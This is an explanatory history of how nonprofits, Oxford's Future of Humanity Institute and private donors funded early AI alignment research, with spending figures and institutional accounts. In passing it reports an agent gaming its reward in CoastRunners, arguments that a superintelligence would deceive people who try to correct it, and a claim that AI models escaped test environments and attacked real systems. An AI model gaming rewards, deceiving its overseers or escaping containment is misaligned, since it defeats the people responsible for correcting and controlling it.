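# Who funded and hosted early AI alignment research outside companies

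## What was early alignment research, and how small was it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The first organisation in the field dates from 2000. For about two decades after that, small nonprofits and university groups did much of the technical work (the mathematics, algorithms and experiments, as opposed to policy or ethics) with money from private donors and foundations. The companies that train the most capable models got involved later, and governments got involved after them.

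### The problem

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a small example of the difficulty. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn it a reward. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly and assumed that the game's score would reflect this. But CoastRunners gives points only for hitting targets along the way, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

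The learning algorithm worked as designed. The researchers had rewarded something easy to measure instead of what they cared about, and after enough searching, the agent found a way to score points without achieving their goal.

The founders of alignment research worried about systems far more capable than any that existed. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A machine much cleverer than its makers would therefore have reasons, by default, to take resources that people were using and to deceive anyone who tried to correct it. Nobody could test this directly at the time, because the argument was about future machines. The closest evidence was a handful of odd results, such as a 2002 experiment the paper cites. In that experiment, a program that evolves designs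 by trial and selection was asked to produce an oscillator. Instead, it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, split the problem into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve it, given that they will make mistakes early on. They called a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned". MIRI announced the document in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, under an earlier title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Until then the institute had usually used the phrase "Friendly AI".

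The word "alignment" never settled on one meaning. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded a nonprofit, preferred a narrower definition. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. In his earlier post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he allowed that an aligned system can make mistakes, even about what its user wants. An assistant that buys the wrong train ticket because it misread a request is aligned in this sense, even though it did not behave as intended. The difference matters less for a history of funding than for theory, because donors paid for work under both definitions. But two researchers who both said they worked on alignment might have disagreed about which problems counted.

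### Where it differs from verification, policy and ethics

Software engineers could already use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets stated requirements. By the 2010s they had verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. A natural question is why this method would not be enough for AI as well.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can be harmful even if the proof is flawless, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be a bad statement of what people want. The paper's example of a bad ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to clean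 up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Further proofs can't catch this kind of error, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Similarly, a proof that the CoastRunners agent got the highest possible score would not have shown that it raced as people wanted.

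Alignment researchers considered verification useful. Soares and Fallenstein called it crucial for extremely reliable programs and left it out of their agenda mainly because many others were already studying it. Russell and colleagues kept it on their list and argued that self-modifying systems would raise new problems for it. The separation between alignment and verification research was therefore partly a division of labour, and some projects included both.

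Researchers in AI policy, or governance, study the people and states that build and use AI, while technical alignment researchers try to change how the AI itself works. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and Oxford, defined the governance problem in a conference talk as devising global norms, policies and institutions for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Governance and technical researchers often shared a building and donors. Dafoe wrote his research agenda for the governance field, *AI Governance* (2018), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which also housed some technical work.

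The separation from AI ethics is more contested. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both took formal shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems, concentrated at first on alignment, where a typical concern was a deceptive superintelligence. AI ethics held its own conferences and focused on fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the communities that AI systems affect. Its typical concerns included biased hiring tools. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that more than 80 percent of research collaborations fall entirely within one field or the other. That figure describes the literature as of 2025 and doesn't show how early the split began.

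Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think the line is a mistake. They argue that if AI safety means preventing harm from AI, it includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, which people in the field often treat as marginal or as something else. They have a point about the logic, and they also note that a discipline's boundary affects who collaborates with whom and who gets heard in public. For the years before 2021, though, the relevant boundary is the one that donors and researchers used. It centered on future, very capable systems, and every estimate of the field's funding depends on it.

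### Who was outside the companies

"Outside companies" here means at independent nonprofits, in university groups, or by individuals living on grants. It makes more sense to group OpenAI with Google DeepMind than with MIRI because it set out to build advanced AI itself, although it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and took a $30 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2017.

The main names appear below. Most of the dates come from the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Several funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

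| Institution or funder | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Nonprofit, originally the Singularity Institute; mathematical alignment research |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford University institute; mostly long-run strategy, some technical work |
| Peter Thiel | until 2015 | Technology investor; a key early donor |
| Jaan Tallinn | by 2012 | Co-founder of Skype; an early donor who gave far more by 2021 |
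| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Nonprofit; grants to university researchers from 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | Foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, now Coefficient Giving; made AI safety a focus area that year |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Research group at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | 2017 | Nonprofit; distributed Tallinn's money until 2019 |
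| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 | Pooled fund for effective altruist donors; increasingly grants to individuals |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | Took over Tallinn's grants from BERI |
| Redwood Research | about 2019 | Nonprofit; expanded in 2021 |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI |

The early period has a clear start in 2000, when MIRI became the first organisation of its kind, but its end is less clear. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI started Anthropic, a company with a large interest in safety. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a matter of general public concern. Research outside companies continued, but companies now made up a much larger share of the field.

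### What the field spent

The best-known attempt to measure the early field is Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar first posted it on the blog of the Center for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit in that movement. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, then republished it as a guest post. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) from superintelligent machines.

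| Year | Estimated spending | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 1.9 times |
| 2016 | $6.56m | 2.0 times |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | 1.6 times |

These sums were tiny compared with investment in AI companies. AI Impacts published a provisional figure of about $5 billion for equity deals with AI start-ups in 2016, more than 700 times the safety estimate for that year. The ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because investment in firms differs from spending on research, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

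The totals also include strategy, outreach, some ethics projects and training in reasoning skills, as well as technical alignment research. In 2014 MIRI and FHI had nearly all the money, about $0.95m and $0.80m respectively. Farquhar describes FHI's share as mostly strategy, so technical alignment work in the strict sense received roughly $1m that year. In the 2016 estimate, the items for technical work add up to roughly $4.7m. About $1.6m of that was at companies and around $3m was outside them, with MIRI accounting for well over half of the $3m.

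Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between half a researcher and one and a half. That is about a dozen people at the four best-known groups. More than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme by then, but many of these were single university projects, each funded by one FLI grant.

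How far can one trust the series? It rests on a few choices, and they push in different directions.

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him. For organisations with only a partial interest, he estimated the relevant fraction. He left out work on topics such as verification or transparency that was done for other reasons, even if it might have been useful for alignment, because he saw no good way to judge its relevance or find the budgets. The series therefore measures the size of a community, and the total amount of relevant research was certainly larger.

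The doubling of spending in 2016 depends a good deal on how Farquhar timed the FLI grants. FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but he tried to count money when the work took place, and universities are slow to release funds. He therefore assumed that every grantee spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of the grant in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the remaining 32 percent later. This money makes up more than half of the increase between 2015 and 2016. If he had counted grants when they were awarded, the large increase would have appeared in 2015 instead. The schedule is reasonable on average, though he warns that it will be wrong for individual grants.

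Regranting, in which a donor gives money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients, can lead to the same dollar being counted twice. For example, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a strategy centre at FHI through FLI. Farquhar counted this funding once, under FHI, and said he might have missed other cases.

The company figures are the weakest part. No firm published a safety budget, so Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time went to safety and multiplied by a very rough $300,000 per person per year, meant to include overheads and computing. At that rate, the rise in company spending between 2015 and 2016, about $0.9m, amounts to three people. The estimate of about $1m for DeepMind also seems to count its new hires for most of 2016, though most of them arrived at the very end of the year.

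This method can count a change of employer as growth in the field. If a researcher paid $30,000 a year by a nonprofit takes a job at OpenAI, the nonprofit's spending falls by $30,000, the company's rises by $300,000, and the field appears to have grown by $270,000, even though it has the same number of researchers. Farquhar noted that such a move could raise a lightly funded researcher's measured cost about tenfold, and that several key people had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. He added that someone might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, in which case the higher figure would be fair, but nobody had the evidence to tell. Part of the series' growth after 2014 therefore reflects researchers changing employers, and the companies' share of the money overstates their share of the people.

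The 2017 figure is the least reliable. Farquhar called his forecasts "a very loose guess". He made them without asking the new university centres how fast they could hire, and he left out FLI's next round of grants and a centre that the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. The factor of 1.6 is therefore not evidence that growth was slowing.

The post gives $1.75m as both the entire field's spending in 2014 and the budget of one nonprofit, MIRI, in 2016. Both figures appear to be correct, and the match is a coincidence, though it can mislead a quick reader. MIRI grew over those two years, but its share of the field's spending fell from a little over half to about a quarter.

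## How did a donor-funded institute do the first technical work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the idea that machines will one day overtake human intelligence and transform the world, and they wanted this to happen soon. The institute gave its purpose on its tax return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

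### From building AI to studying its risks

Yudkowsky, who was 20, at first assumed that an intelligence greater than ours would also be more moral, so he thought the priority was to build one quickly. Between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology that draws heavily on old web pages and mailing lists.

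The institute's purpose included the word "Friendly" from the start, and in 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a design document on how to keep a self-improving machine's goals in line with human values. At that point he still expected a clever machine to turn out well unless somebody botched it, which made friendliness one design feature among many. By about 2003 he expected such a machine to turn out badly unless somebody first solved a hard problem, so the problem had to be solved before the machine was built.

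The institute's official purpose changed more slowly. From 2007 its mission was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI. The 2010 version added the aims of creating a research community and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. Even the 2013 version, as Rice quotes it, said the institute would "as necessary" build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals. The institute never came close to building one. Its one early engineering project, a programming language for AI called Flare, ran from 2001 to 2003.

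### The first donors

The institute began taking donations in April 2001, when it received tax-exempt status, and an early web page described it as funded solely by individual donors. In 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where more rich people were interested in technology. That December Peter Thiel offered to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. Such an offer also works as an advertisement, because it gives other people a reason to donate before a deadline. Donations reached the limit in February 2006, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors the same month. In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered a similar match of up to $125,000.

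Much of the institute's activity in these years looked nothing like research, but it was how the institute found people and money. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference that started at Stanford. Yudkowsky wrote several years of essays on rational thinking and in 2009 set up LessWrong, a community blog on the subject. In 2010 he began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction. According to Rice, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first heard of it through the Harry Potter story.

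Tallinn valued the Summit for spreading ideas about AI risk. In a 2011 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he also said he wanted research to produce tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from expected norms (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn conceded that it was hard to put a value on such tools so long before anybody needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

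### Karnofsky's critique

Donors kept asking GiveWell about the institute. In a GiveWell (2010) blog post, Karnofsky said he didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He explained his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which he posted on LessWrong so that the institute's supporters would read it.

He first granted the institute everything it hoped for. Suppose its researchers build a vastly superhuman machine, write an argument that its goals are Friendly, and get a hundred of the world's most intelligent people to check it. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The proof might contain a mistake. The formal definition of safety might fail to capture what the programmers meant, or might capture it faithfully when what they meant was itself catastrophic. The machine's model of the world might be wrong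 in some way that shows only after it has started to act. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these places would be fatal, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. (Russell and colleagues later made a similar point about verification, where a correct proof can rest on a bad requirement.)

Karnofsky's second objection rested on a distinction between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out which route scores best and displays it, and the user can accept the route, change the settings or ignore it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best-scoring action. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software has these two steps, calculating and acting, and that programmers can leave out the second. In his view, a very intelligent tool would have no motive to trick anybody and could help its users think about how to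 build a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He thought the institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and that by working towards Friendly agents it was promoting the more dangerous design.

The closest thing to an answer Karnofsky found was an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering machine needs goals, because it has to decide what to think about and how to search for an answer. Karnofsky thought this was vague and inconsistent with how existing software behaves. Supporters had also argued that people would build agents to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to stop and apply Friendliness theory. That reply has held up better than his expectation that advanced AI would normally take the form of tools. Companies went on to build agents, and in an interview with the Brazilian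 magazine Exame (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026), Nate Soares of MIRI pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems.

Third, Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked. In his view, Friendliness theory mattered only if general AI arrived in a sudden jump, before lesser tools had changed the world so much that the theory no longer applied. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the computer existed, and gave a probability of over 90 percent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless.

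He criticised the organisation just as harshly. It had few impressive endorsements, and he doubted that even Thiel agreed with its specific views, rather than just liking the Summit or ambitious technology in general. It avoided tests of its own competence while its supporters claimed unusual insight into rationality. Its staff spent most of their time on work other than AI or theory. In 2009 a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. According to Rice, an intern discovered the theft.

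Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. He still called the reduction of existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in an earmarked fund until a better opportunity came along. He also rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

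Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, had read a draft of the critique. He conceded that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but never clearly answered by the institute in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the organisation was "undergoing comprehensive changes". He and Yudkowsky each followed up with a longer reply, and Yudkowsky's addressed the tool argument. The critique became LessWrong's most-upvoted article, according to the LessWrong Wiki's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

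### Full-time mathematics

In 2012 the institute spun off its rationality training as a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. That December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a different organisation despite the similar name. On January 30, 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in April it announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI and cut back on outreach. Several of these changes closely match Karnofsky's complaints, but his critique can't have been the only cause, since Muehlhauser was already arguing for the shift in a question-and-answer series that began in 2011.

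MIRI had very few mathematicians on its staff, so it invited outside researchers to workshops. The first, on logic, probability and reflection, ran for a week in November 2012, and the second ran for three weeks in April 2013. Staff looked for technical people who might want to come, had them work on open problems together, and hoped that some would continue afterwards, which some did. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) describes how the work was divided in October 2013. Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and the workshops, and Muehlhauser was also trying out grant writing and small outreach projects. Yudkowsky needed to describe a set of open problems as fast as he could, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". A researcher named Paul was still developing a result from the first workshop, on how a system of logic might assign probabilities to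 its own statements.

MIRI also recruited through workshops. It had held seven in the original series by May 2014. In 2015 it ran six three-day introductory workshops and a three-week summer programme for possible hires. Soares and several other researchers joined in March 2014, and he was executive director by June 2015, after Muehlhauser left for Open Philanthropy. MIRI had so few people that a couple of departures could end a line of research. It published a second agenda in July 2016, on aligning systems built with machine learning, and scaled it back a year later because two of the researchers had left and a third had taken leave.

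MIRI published its results on its website, on a forum it opened for the purpose in November 2014, or as online preprints. The best known, *Logical Induction* (2016), gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Soares later complained that the field of AI had no venue for a paper whose main message was that its authors had become a little less confused about something. He also admitted that his own attempts at academic papers had explained this badly.

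Donor money made this kind of work possible. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, an outside guide for donors, described MIRI's output as mathematics "unlikely to be produced by academics" and gave this as a reason for the institute to exist. A doctoral student who spent four years on how an ideal agent should trust its own successors would have had trouble finding a job. Yudkowsky never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He would have had trouble entering a doctoral program, but MIRI's donors didn't require a degree.

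MIRI's donors also didn't referee its papers. A university group has to face criticism from strangers through journals, hiring committees and grant panels, but MIRI got most of its criticism from people who already shared its concerns. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside computer scientists to assess some of MIRI's papers. MIRI (2016) described their reviews as "generally negative".

### Raising the money every year

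By 2015 MIRI had an income of about $1.6 million and was spending about $1.65 million. A good part of the income came from public fundraising campaigns, which it ran twice in some years. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) called that summer's total the largest the institute had ever raised.

| Campaign | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 |
| End of 2017 | over $2.5m | over 300 |
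| End of 2018 | $946,981 | 345 |
| End of 2019 | $601,120 | about 260 |

The 2018 figures are those of MIRI (2018); Rice has slightly higher ones, probably because a few late gifts came in.

The number of donors varied much less than the amount they gave. The average gift in the summer of 2015 was about $2,400. The big swings came from a few people who had made money in cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, gave $500,000 worth of its currency around January 2014. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, accounted for $763,970 of the 2017 total.

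In May 2021 Buterin gave another $4.4 million, and MIRI received a second donation, worth $15.6 million, in a cryptocurrency called MakerDAO. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the second donation a year. Together the two gifts were worth more than four times the total raised by all the campaigns in the table. MIRI ran no formal campaign between 2019 and 2025 because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 meant it didn't need to. But income that depends on the price of a few cryptocurrencies is hard to plan around. MIRI aims to keep two years of spending in reserve.

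### The decision not to publish

In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

The research followed new directions that MIRI had taken up alongside its older mathematics. Soares described their aim as "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians, like a ten-year-old today, couldn't make sense of how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity. A twenty-year-old now can, because mathematicians have since worked out the necessary concepts and passed them on. He thought people were still at the 1700 stage with ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal. The new projects tested such ideas in software, much of it written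 in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. One theme was to find a training method that was transparent from the beginning, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments.

One of Soares's reasons for secrecy was that insights into alignment might speed up AI in general. He used two comparisons to show why this was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each result, where ordinary computer arithmetic gives a single approximate number. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventors could publish it without helping people who only wanted speed. Researchers relied on probability theory to discover methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this itself. A good theory of alignment might resemble either one, and whoever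 found it might not know which for years.

He also reported that MIRI's researchers, himself included, tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few of them gave MIRI anything useful in return. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's work on decision theory, and people who had read the papers often misunderstood what they were for.

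These reasons are not entirely consistent. If practitioners ignored MIRI's published theories, the next ones were unlikely to speed anybody up soon. Soares answered that the danger would come later, once a theory had succeeded. The point about inhibition holds even if the danger was imaginary, but the evidence for it is what researchers said about their own thinking.

He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, would get less scientific feedback from outside, and would have more trouble raising money, because prospective donors couldn't see whether the work was worth supporting. He expected to offset some of the recruitment problem, but not to reduce most of the other drawbacks.

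Probably only donors would have funded MIRI's unpublished research. University researchers who stop publishing soon stop getting grants and promotions, and a government agency would have had no papers to send to reviewers. Companies keep plenty of research secret, and Soares compared the policy to a start-up in "stealth mode", but start-up investors expect a product, and he said MIRI's algorithms would not sort pictures of cats "anytime soon". That left people who trusted MIRI's staff enough to fund work they couldn't see. Soares hinted at this when he said that the policy's drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier, and that it had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint.

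In reviewing its disappointing 2019 fundraising campaign, MIRI listed its secrecy among the causes, along with low cryptocurrency prices, donors who bunched their gifts into alternate years for tax reasons, and supporters who had left well-paid jobs to work on the problem themselves. Larger grants, especially from Open Philanthropy, more than made up the shortfall.

Some of the research stayed public. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined in 2018, kept his work open, and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant continued to publish. But in December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, reported that some of the directions begun in 2017 had progressed more slowly than expected. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, more than in any previous year, and nobody outside can judge the value of the research it didn't publish. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025),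 a reader asked for at least a list of the projects that weren't too dangerous to describe, with their costs. A MIRI employee replied that people overrated the role of secrecy, and that it wasn't the reason MIRI published no complete list of outputs and budgets. If so, MIRI could have given its donors an account that they didn't get.

### Giving up on the research

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. For a time it had more money than it had plans to spend. In November 2021 it offered up to $1.2 million in bounties for a dataset of stories annotated with the reasoning behind them. It received few submissions and closed the project in 2024.

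MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI was judging speed relative to AI companies, which leaves open whether the theorems were any good. It was also judging other groups' work, and many researchers elsewhere would dispute its conclusion. It is unusual for a research institute to say this about work it spent two decades raising money for.

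Yudkowsky had made the same case in public since 2022, and in March 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy change were now the top priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. In June 2024, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team, who had carried on MIRI's original mathematical programme, left to work independently.

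By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a governance team that was drafting an international agreement to halt superintelligence development. Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. MIRI (2025) mentions "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" in one sentence near the end of its list of activities. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which now included most of the governance work. In the Exame interview Soares compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. He wanted the United States and China to track advanced chips the way states track fissile material.

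MIRI said in 2024 that it did not know whether the people who had paid for its mathematics would pay for its newer work. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, was partly a way to find out. The target was $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The number of donors was almost the same as in 2018, though more than half were new. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, which more than covered the shortfall. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, almost three times what the whole fundraiser had raised, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

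## How did the work enter universities?

MIRI could hire anyone its donors would pay for, but it had no students, and few machine-learning researchers used its papers. Other donors funded university work through an institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty, a grant competition open to academics anywhere, and a centre in the computer science department at Berkeley.

### An institute among philosophers

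Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with money from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to Oxford on a postdoctoral fellowship, heard that Martin planned to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), repeats a story that Oxford seated the two men together at a donors' dinner, though he says the details are hazy. A small part of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

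Bostrom hired three researchers. They had no duty to teach, and at first they did little work on AI. Their first major project, which the European Union funded, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of the three, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that for a time staff had to pay the bills by writing papers that other academics would recognise as normal work, sometimes on less relevant topics. He quotes a complaint from those years that the institute had too little private money, so it had to chase academic grants, and that private donors might then hold the papers against it.

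The institute's later funding included £0.9 million from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all relied on the same few models of catastrophes might all go wrong together. Sandberg calls the research useful but not a natural fit, and FHI eventually handed it over to another Oxford group. His figures for the main sources of money are these:

| Source | Period | Amount |
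|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School (James Martin's gift) | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council, for work on uncertainty and precaution | after 2014 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
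| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

AI became a main subject at FHI because of a book that Bostrom began in 2009. The book was about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, FHI hired its first technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Armstrong worked on problems such as how to confine a machine to answering questions and how to build one that people can interrupt. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in this work. FHI's researchers responded by attending and publishing at AI conferences, which MIRI found hard to do with its own mathematics.

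The technical group was always a small part of FHI, but several people who spent time in it became important elsewhere. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, counts FHI's researchers among the first to do experiments on alignment as well as theory. He notes that Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output and is now used in every major language model. FHI deserves some credit for Leike's start in the field, but researchers at companies developed the method later.

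Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given over FHI's first decade, and at the time it was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to around 40 staff, with separate teams on biological threats and AI governance, and for a few years it could choose its own subjects. FHI had lacked money in its early years, but much of this grant was never spent. According to Sandberg, the faculty had too few administrators to process new hires, and later it stopped most hiring.

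Cambridge followed Oxford with two centres. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began in 2016, with FHI as a partner. In 2015 FHI and CSER won a joint grant of about £1 million for policy and technical research. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human AI, but the university closed FHI in 2024.

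### Two accounts of the closure

FHI's hiring and fundraising were frozen in 2020, and after that the institute could take on people only by negotiating exceptions. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. It answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement that began "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and said it had decided to close the institute after such consideration. It recognised the institute's contribution and said others at Oxford were likely to continue the research. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quoted a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and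 thanked the researchers but gave no reason. The only specific explanation comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university said it didn't have the operational capacity to manage FHI.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg put it more strongly, describing a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The institute also lost research to the delays. During the first wave of Covid-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that he wanted to extend to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but accepting it proved too difficult, partly because Kulveit would have used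 it to hire outside software engineers. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and other measures were meant to throttle the institute.

People closer to the university's side who had dealt with FHI say its staff thought rules didn't apply to them. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a phone card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. These were minor matters, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run FHI's administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received.

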